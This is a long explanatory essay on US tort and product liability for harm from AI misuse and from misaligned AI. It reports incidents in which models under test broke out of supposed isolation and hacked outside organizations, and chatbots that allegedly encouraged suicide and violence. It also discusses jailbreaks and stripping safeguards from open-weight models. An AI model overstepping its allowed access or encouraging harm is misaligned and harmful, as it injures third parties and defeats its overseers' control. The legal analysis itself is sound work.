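# Tort and product liability for AI misuse and for harm from misaligned AI

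## How liability works, and two ways AI causes harm

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. Tort law covers car crashes, botched surgery and exploding bottles, and people in the United States now bring tort suits against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Judges in the fifty states made most of this law, case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law compensates victims, and the prospect of paying them is supposed to make companies careful in advance. How well that works for AI depends partly on how the harm comes about.

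In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

The other case involves no criminal. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the models attacked outsiders using basic techniques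 such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

If the allegations are true, the shooting is a case of misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally or recklessly causes with an AI system's help. The break-ins are a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user wanted. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a clearer, hypothetical example of misalignment, in which a user asks a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts.

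People disagree about what to call the real incidents. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its own a containment failure and contrasted it with OpenAI's, in which the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of isolation. Mike Masnick, writing at Techdirt in August 2026, objected to calling either set of models "rogue", since they were pursuing the goal they had been given by whatever means worked. The label probably matters less for liability than it seems to, because a court cannot collect damages from a model and so will look for a person or company that could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

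Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. In March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. He alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided his son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). By his account, this happened during delusions that ended in his son's suicide. A person would have carried out the attack, but the father says the idea came from the chatbot, and presumably nobody at Google intended that.

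### Negligence and the price of care

Negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the rule that applies by default. A plaintiff has to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress how wide this duty is for physical injury and property damage: a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.
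- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of reasonable care. Courts consider precedent and expert opinion, and they treat a broken safety statute or a neglected industry standard as strong evidence.
- **Cause.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the two are closely enough connected. Lawyers call the required closeness proximate cause, and courts often judge it by whether the harm was foreseeable.
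- **Harm.** The plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Interference in an election, for example, fits badly.

A plaintiff must prove all of these to win. OpenAI's reply in the Florida State case disputes duty and foreseeability. If this argument succeeds, the court won't need to decide whether ChatGPT's safeguards were adequate.

In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbor. A defendant fails to take reasonable care when B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, L is the loss it would avert, and P is the probability of that loss. Jurors usually hear a vaguer instruction about what a reasonable person would do, but the formula describes how economists and many judges think about breach.

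Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model released without screening for dangerous requests has a 3 percent chance each year of contributing to a $200 million loss. A filter costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by $4 million a year (2 percent of $200 million), so a company that leaves the filter out is negligent. Adding a team of human reviewers for another $3 million a year would cut the chance from 1 percent to half a percent. This would reduce the expected loss by only another $1 million a year, so the company can reasonably do without the reviewers.

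The table below compares what the company would pay each year under negligence and under strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant was careless. It assumes that victims always sue and recover their whole loss whenever the rule entitles them to anything.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss to victims | Company's total cost, negligence | Company's total cost, strict liability |
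|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Filter | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Filter and reviewers | $4 million | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |

Under both rules, the filter alone is the cheapest choice, and the company can work that out before anyone is hurt. This is how liability, which arises only after harm, is meant to encourage care beforehand. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) describes the goal as precautions whose cost is justified by the damages they avert. Victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected loss under negligence, but the company bears it under strict liability, which gives the company a reason to look for a precaution that no plaintiff's lawyer has thought of, or to hold the model back.

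This result depends heavily on the assumption about victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login a criminal steals with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. If victims recovered in only one disaster out of ten, a company with no precautions would expect to pay $600,000 a year, less than the price of the filter, so under either rule it would save money by leaving the filter out. A company can also be judgment-proof, meaning that the damages exceed everything it and its insurers could pay. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Delay weakens the incentive too, since years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, although van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of long litigation itself frightens companies.

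All of this concerns compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's actual loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they generally reserve them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of a known danger. In principle, punitive damages could also correct for victims who never sue. If only one victim in ten sues, a court could restore the figures in the table by multiplying that victim's award by ten.

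### Strict liability and defective products

American courts impose strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful models could conceivably be added to the list. But they note that courts rarely add activities, and usually don't hold a maker strictly liable on this basis once the maker no longer has the dangerous object.

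Product liability is the more likely route. It makes the makers and sellers of a product liable for harm caused by a defect, and Sharkey traces its strict form to mass production. A person hurt by an exploding soda bottle could not find out what had gone wrong on the assembly line, so courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness in such cases. A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its blueprint. A product has a design defect when the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about risks that are not obvious.

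A misaligned model's flaw is in every copy, so it looks much more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, though one could argue that it is the latter because the model departs from what its maker intended. Most of the argument about AI is over design and warnings, where strict liability is less strict than its name suggests. Most courts judge warnings by reasonableness and designs by a risk-utility test, which asks whether a design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Some also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. A plaintiff who has to show that a safer design was available at acceptable cost is proving something very close to the negligence test, B < P × L.

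*How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes alternative designs that plaintiffs in chatbot cases propose, such as flat refusals to discuss methods of self-harm and automatic disengagement when a user is in crisis. The firm expects these claims to depend on evidence that such designs were feasible.

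Product liability helps a plaintiff mainly because the court examines the product, whereas a negligence case would have to reconstruct what went on inside the company. Sharkey regards this as a large advantage because developers' practices are so opaque. Product liability also covers suppliers of components, which could include a company whose model somebody else has built into an app.

### Is a model a product?

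If an AI model is not a "product", a plaintiff can still sue for negligence, but she loses the strict liability claims. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the standard legal summary of 1965, lists an automobile, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Courts have excluded services, at first to protect doctors, architects and other professionals from strict liability for their judgment. They have also generally excluded ideas and words, so the publisher of a game or a film is not strictly liable for a defective story.

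Software has never fitted either category well. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that, in the few decisions on the question, courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) still describes the legal status of language models as unclear. Sharkey would drop the old categories and let a claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. This approach follows the law's purpose, but a judge would have to assess how dangerous a model is before knowing which law governs it.

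### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most widely cited ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had moved to dismiss the suit, so Judge Anne Conway had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational model at Google, but Google refused to release it to the public, citing company safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021, founded Character Technologies, and launched Character A.I., an app on which users talk with chatbots playing fictional people, celebrities and others. Google later supplied the computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

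Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual, and also with one labeled a licensed therapist. When asked, many of the characters insisted that they were real people. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character Daenerys that he could come home to her right now. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

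His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let nearly all the other claims proceed, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn.

A duty to prevent a suicide usually arises from physical custody, and Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty under a broader rule of Florida law, which imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control. On the facts alleged, releasing the app created such a risk.

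The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The defendants had relied mostly on analogies to video games and social media, and had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

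Conway held that Character A.I. is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations and about design choices: the app did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

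Lawyers have read this very differently. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's own side, announced that the language model itself is a product and that its output is not protected speech. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, also said Conway ruled the output unprotected. Arnold & Porter, by contrast, wrote that the product question "remained open". The text of the order supports neither side. Conway declined to call the output speech yet, but she did not rule that it isn't speech, and she did answer the product question, for one app and one class of claims. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, and Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, are closer to the order because both tie the holding to design defects. Conway also allowed the claim that Google had supplied a defective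 component, and the alleged defect was the language model's humanlike manner. That gives Garcia's lawyers some support for calling a model a product, but Conway never said so in general terms.

She also did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, partly because the case would go forward even if they won the appeal, as MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported. The parties settled in January 2026, before she ruled on the merits. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

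The question is now before other courts. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court has coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, and that court could rule on the question. A federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause another ChatGPT suit, over a murder-suicide, but the dispute was about whether to wait for a parallel state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify certain AI systems as products. Ulmer and colleagues observe that a company that would eventually win on the law may first have to hand over its internal testing and risk assessments, or may settle for fear of an unpredictable verdict.

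Google is now challenging the distinction that Conway drew. In the Gavalas case, it argues that the father's claims mention design but are really about the chatbot's output, which product liability does not cover, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The argument has some force because a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its conversation. It would be much weaker in a suit over a model that broke into another company's servers, because the complaint would not be about words.

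## Legal analysis: when a user does the harm

The victim of a crime committed with a model's help may never have used the model. She can sue the criminal, but he may be dead, in prison or broke, so her lawyer will consider suing the company that built the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a simple case in which a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals could use it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, somebody uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. He could not have built the worm without the model, and those safeguards would have stopped him from building it with the model. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law, but their example assumes most of what a real plaintiff would have to prove.

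### Duty to a stranger

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organization RAND, conclude that the general duty of reasonable care already applies to AI developers, whether or not a legislature ever passes a law about AI. That duty covers the worm's victims, because the worm damaged their property. Someone whose bank account the hacker emptied might do worse, since courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises that complication. (He also co-wrote the article with van der Merwe, so the agreement among these three works counts for less than it would otherwise.)

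A judge can still rule that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, because lawsuits against them would do more harm than good. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive recklessly, yet courts have held that dealers need not check whether a customer has a license. Ramakrishnan gives two AI examples where liability seems just as misplaced. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. In the other, a model sends email so efficiently that a criminal's malware reaches many more computers. He finds it highly implausible that a developer should be liable merely for releasing such a model, and he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. But he rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has come close to that view, arguing that liability should arise only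 from specific applications, not from the general model they are built on.

Plaintiffs have more trouble when they claim that a company failed to intervene. The common law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger or restrain a criminal without a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the best-known exception, the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The plaintiff in the Florida State shooting suit claims that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police may need to investigate a specific plan, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A chatbot company is not obviously like a therapist, and OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. The plaintiff probably has a stronger argument that the company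 created the danger by releasing its product, which is roughly how Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia*.

The answer also depends on where the victim sues. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect states to disagree about AI misuse as they have about guns. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, victims sued OpenAI in California, where it is based. The company replied that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools and firearms rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

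### When a crime breaks the chain

If the court finds a duty, the company will argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act like the criminal's an intervening cause, and it can relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. For example, if a landlord ignores a broken lock in a building where burglaries are common, this is careless only because of the risk of burglary, so it would be odd to excuse the landlord because a burglar came in. Similarly, a developer that leaves out a safeguard against computer crime can't easily defend itself by arguing that a criminal caused the harm.

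Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think that most American courts accept this principle, but that some in practice require the misconduct to have been especially foreseeable, and some refuse to impose liability even when it was foreseeable. They add that a court that dislikes the result can call the crime unforeseeable.

Much therefore depends on how precisely the company had to foresee the crime. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned. That is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about him, because a company can't report a plan it has no reason to suspect. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT is badly designed. A designer needs only to foresee that some users will plan violence, just as a carmaker foresees crashes without knowing who will crash.

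Developers themselves have supplied a good deal of evidence on that broader question. In 2023 several of them made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for misuse, including whether the models might make weapons easier to develop. A company that signed would have trouble convincing a jury that nobody could have foreseen such misuse. It could argue that the particular harm had never happened before, and Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey agree that the novelty of many AI risks may help defendants, but that argument gets weaker with every incident. However, a developer who tests for a dangerous capability and finds it has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation as well.

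The plaintiff must also show that the model was a factual cause of the crime, though it need not be the only one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the British prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion on the app Replika that he intended to kill the Queen and received encouraging replies. He was caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Because this was a criminal case against the user, the court did not have to decide whether Replika's maker was liable. In a California civil case, the jury would ask whether the company's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes. This test usually leads to the same result as asking whether the harm would have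 happened without that carelessness.

### Negligent entrustment

Negligent entrustment means supplying something to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. For example, a person who lends his car to a drunk friend can be liable for the crash, even though nothing is wrong with the car. The Florida State plaintiffs have pleaded negligent entrustment against OpenAI, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*.

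The claim is useful to victims because it depends on what the company knew about one user. A model that is safe enough for the public could still be the wrong thing to give to a man who has spent a week asking how to derail trains. Product liability is little help in that situation because the model may not be defective.

It is also hard to prove, because a company usually knows almost nothing about a new customer. The traditional cases involve physical objects, so a judge might not extend the doctrine to a service. But a company that runs a model on its own servers is in one respect worse placed than the car's owner, because it receives every message and can cut the user off at any point, while the owner can do nothing once his friend has driven away.

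OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account because of its contents, but the shooter opened a second one. The ban shows that the company took a precaution, but also that it had reason to worry about this person. A court would have to decide how much effort reasonable care required to keep a banned user out. The company's failure to block the second account would be much harder to defend if the shooter had reused a phone number or payment card than if the shooter had used a new name and device.

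### Safeguards as alternative designs

A product's design can be defective if it is unsafe for foreseeable uses, even ones its maker didn't intend. For example, a chair should be able to hold someone standing on it. Criminal use can also be foreseeable, so a plaintiff can argue that a model should have been harder to misuse.

Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works poorly for misuse, because the consumer is the person committing the crime and the model did what he wanted. The risk-utility test fits better because it includes the danger to everyone. It became the favored test for product design in the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes the Restatement as guidance that courts often treat almost like a statute. Under it, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative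 design would have reduced the risk.

A victim of misuse has her greatest advantage in showing that a safer alternative design was available, because developers already sell such designs. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of trouble), and ban accounts. Some also check who their customers are. Ramakrishnan describes two recent examples. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted requests on some topics to a less capable model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lets users verify their identity in order to do high-risk cybersecurity work. A plaintiff suing another company that had neither safeguard could cite both as alternative designs.

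The same evidence supports an ordinary negligence claim, because courts give so much weight to industry standards. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey therefore warn developers who skip common practices, such as searching for weaknesses before release or monitoring use, to replace them with something comparably rigorous. They also point out that a safety-minded company can raise the legal standard for its competitors by publishing its methods. A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning in 2023, when he let cities proceed with claims against Hyundai and Kia over a wave of car thefts because the companies had sold cars without the immobilizers that most of their rivals fitted as standard.

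A court would weigh a safeguard's cost against the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected yearly loss falls by $25 million, from $50 million to $25 million. Leaving out the filter would be careless because it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

The result changes if the filter also turns away doctors and security researchers, at a cost to them of $10 million a year. The full burden is then $30 million, and leaving the filter out is reasonable. Ramakrishnan thinks a major advantage of negligence over strict liability in misuse cases is that it can count these lost benefits. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company must pay whenever a user uses the answer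 for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far more often than is desirable. Making it pay only when giving the answer was unjustified brings its interests much closer to the public's.

The plaintiff also has to prove that the filter would more likely than not have stopped the attack that injured her. The filter in the example stops half of attacks, which falls just short of that standard, so she needs evidence about her own case. The company may have kept the attacker's messages, and an expert could test whether a competitor's filter stops them. Such a test is rarely possible with a gun or a car.

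Then the jury may have to divide the blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects to treating an AI harm as the act of either the user or the developer alone, and notes that tort law has long had ways to spread liability over several parties. How a state does this greatly affects deterrence. Suppose the jury assigns 90 percent of the fault to the attacker and 10 percent to the company. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $5 billion from the company if the attacker can't pay. A company without the filter then faces expected damages of $50 million a year, well above the filter's $20 million cost. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company owes $500 million after an attack, or $5 million a year on average. Skipping the filter would then save it $15 million a year, even if every victim sued and won.

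### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected internet companies from many suits over their users' behavior. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. OpenAI has invoked it in a case about a teenager's suicide, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*.

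The lawyers in the Florida State case reply that ChatGPT generates its answers itself. This seems right for most chatbot output. Under the statute, anyone who helps create or develop content, even in part, is a provider of that content. OpenAI could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote in response to what the user typed, but the same could be said of many human authors. The defense would be stronger if the chatbot had only found and quoted a web page.

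Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design. Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and drivers crashed while trying to record high speeds. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar a design claim over the filter, and sent the case back without deciding whether Snap was liable. Hyperdimensional therefore overstates the result when it says Snap "has been found to have tort liability". The approach later succeeded at trial in California, where jurors in March 2026 held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media after her lawyers focused on addictive features, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

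The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In its *Garcia* motion, reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared the case to suits over music, films and television that courts had dismissed. The free-speech group FIRE supported the company's attempt to appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) treats civil liability, like government regulation, as a threat to expression. The widow suing over the Florida State shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court has settled the question, but Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggests that one could do so in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

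Even if a chatbot's words are speech, they may not be protected when they help someone commit a crime. The closest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a murder manual called *Hit Man*. A man followed its instructions and killed three people, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer will not concede this, so a plaintiff who can show only carelessness would be asking a court to go further than *Rice* did. Her case would be easier if the model had written a working computer worm, which does damage without anybody reading it, than if it had discussed how newspapers cover shootings.

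### Help from elsewhere, jailbreaks and open weights

OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the Florida State gunman publicly available information and did not encourage illegal activity, according to TVP World's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in shooting*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the chatbot seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously show an intent to kill.

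These are separate arguments. If the questions looked innocent, the company may have taken reasonable care even though the answers helped a killer. If the answers were available elsewhere, the crime might have happened without ChatGPT, and the plaintiff would fail to prove causation. Availability also affects the value of a safeguard. If half of the attackers stopped by the $20 million filter discussed earlier would switch to another model and succeed, the filter would avert only $12.5 million of expected loss, and omitting it would no longer be careless.

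A plaintiff can answer that a model gives more help than the same information in a library. It can pick out the relevant facts, adapt them to the user's circumstances and correct the user's mistakes. How much this adds will vary by crime. It probably adds very little for someone who wants to know when a student union is busy, and a great deal for an amateur trying to write a worm. Courts will need expert evidence on how much the model added, and developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities are an obvious source.

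Jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, lets the company blame the user, who has deliberately defeated a precaution and usually broken the terms of use. Krook would make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. But punishing the user would not settle whether the company's precautions were good enough, and the terms of use do not bind a victim who never agreed to them. Since everyone in the industry knows about jailbreaks, a court that judges by foreseeability should give little weight to the mere fact that one occurred and should ask how difficult it was. A company has a good claim to have taken reasonable care if its filter withstood months of attacks by paid experts before falling to an entirely new technique, but a poor one if the filter fails when a user claims to be writing a novel.

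The hardest cases involve open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and alter a copy. Users can then undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The developer can't ban these users, read their messages or recall the copies.

Developers of open models can appeal to the rule that protects makers of sound components. If a company sells a sound valve and somebody else builds it into a dangerous machine, the valve maker is generally not liable. Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly adapts them to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable for a wrong diagnosis, unless the developer had reason to suspect the university would be careless. A general-purpose model can be altered in so many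 ways that the changes are hard to foresee or insure against.

This reasoning is less persuasive when the alteration is the removal of safeguards, because that is a specific change that users are well known to make. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers to release potentially dangerous systems in ways that minimize the chance of safeguards being removed. For open weights, the most effective precaution may be not to publish them, and a court considering that precaution has to weigh everything the public would lose. Ramakrishnan's list of those losses includes independent safety research, competition with a few large companies, and tools for people defending computer networks. He thinks the case for publishing will get stronger as dangerous capabilities spread, since criminals will have other models to use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese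 open models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. An open developer may therefore have a decent defense for releasing a model that many others already match, but a much weaker one for releasing the first model with a dangerous capability.

Product liability may not apply to a model released for free, because it generally applies to commercial sellers. Negligence is not limited to commercial sellers. It also covers a developer that never meant to release its weights but guarded them so poorly that a criminal stole them.

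### Guns and platforms

Courts have faced similar questions about gun makers and social media companies, and the Supreme Court has recently sided with the defendants in both kinds of case.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A federal statute allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family said the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms and had recommended its posts to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and failing to remove it did not amount to knowingly helping with the attack.

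In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued gun makers over guns that traffickers had bought from American dealers and taken across the border. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains the exception Mexico relied on, which covers a maker that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby causes the harm. Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this argument because a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) highlights this passage.

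Neither case decides whether a developer is liable for negligence, though lawyers for AI companies will quote both. Aiding and abetting requires knowing participation in someone else's wrong, but a company can be negligent without knowing that a crime is under way. No federal statute gives AI developers the protection that gun makers have, and even the gun statute lets victims sue a seller for negligent entrustment.

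The facts differ too. The family in *Taamneh* did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, but plaintiffs say the Florida State gunman used ChatGPT to plan his. A gun works the same way for a murderer as for a target shooter, and its maker never learns who is holding it. But a hosted model receives a description of what the user wants before it provides anything, and the company can examine that description, even though it is sometimes a lie.

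Judges may nevertheless share the worry behind these decisions that a lawsuit can become a way to regulate an industry legislators have chosen to leave alone. In the Mexican case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Mexico was faulting gun makers for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", as Howe reported in *Justices reject Mexico's suit*. An AI developer could make the same complaint about a suit over a missing filter. Its position would be weaker in California and New York, which now require developers of the most powerful models to disclose their precautions against certain kinds of catastrophic misuse. A plaintiff can use those disclosures to compare what the company said it would do with what it did.

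## Legal analysis: when the model acts on its own

In the July 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models attacked three organizations that had nothing to do with the company's security tests. A victim who sued over such an attack would avoid the hardest part of a misuse case because no human criminal was involved. The company could not argue that someone else's crime broke the chain of causation, and the jury could not put most of the blame on a criminal. The developer trained the model and, in a test of this kind, also chose its task, tools and network connection.

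Other parts of the case get harder. The plaintiff has to say what the company should have done differently, although the company itself may not know why the model acted as it did. She may also have fewer claims available. Product liability covers things that somebody sells or distributes, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it does not cover a model that a company runs only for its own purposes. Developers use their most powerful models internally to speed up AI research, and many people in the industry expect some of the worst risks to come from this internal use. A person harmed by such a model probably has to rely on negligence.

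### Injuries without a remedy

Negligence law protects people mainly against bodily injury and property damage, and a misaligned model could do a great deal of harm without causing either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails did not damage or impair the company's computers. Ramakrishnan cites the case in discussing a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database. The model destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. In his view, tort law currently gives that company no remedy. A person who did the same might violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that statute is aimed at intentional intrusion, and the developer did not intend any.

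Theft and fraud raise a similar problem, because the victims have lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that relied on the books could not recover its loss from the accountants. Ramakrishnan thinks a court applying that rule strictly would also shield the developer of a model that commits fraud, which he finds absurd. He wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

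He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let fraud victims who, too, had lost only money sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who cheated them, because the bank had reason to suspect him. A developer whose model has deceived people in tests similarly has reason to suspect the model, so extending the ruling to developers seems modest. But no court has done so yet, and until one does, victims of theft will have a much weaker claim than victims of physical accidents.

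### Which precaution was missing?

Some failures are easy to explain to a jury. Anthropic meant to cut its test environment off from the internet but didn't, and a plaintiff could call that careless without explaining machine learning. The case against OpenAI is harder because its models got out by exploiting a software flaw that nobody knew about. A plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable company would not have relied on a single barrier, or would have watched the models closely enough to stop them. California has sued OpenAI over that break-in.

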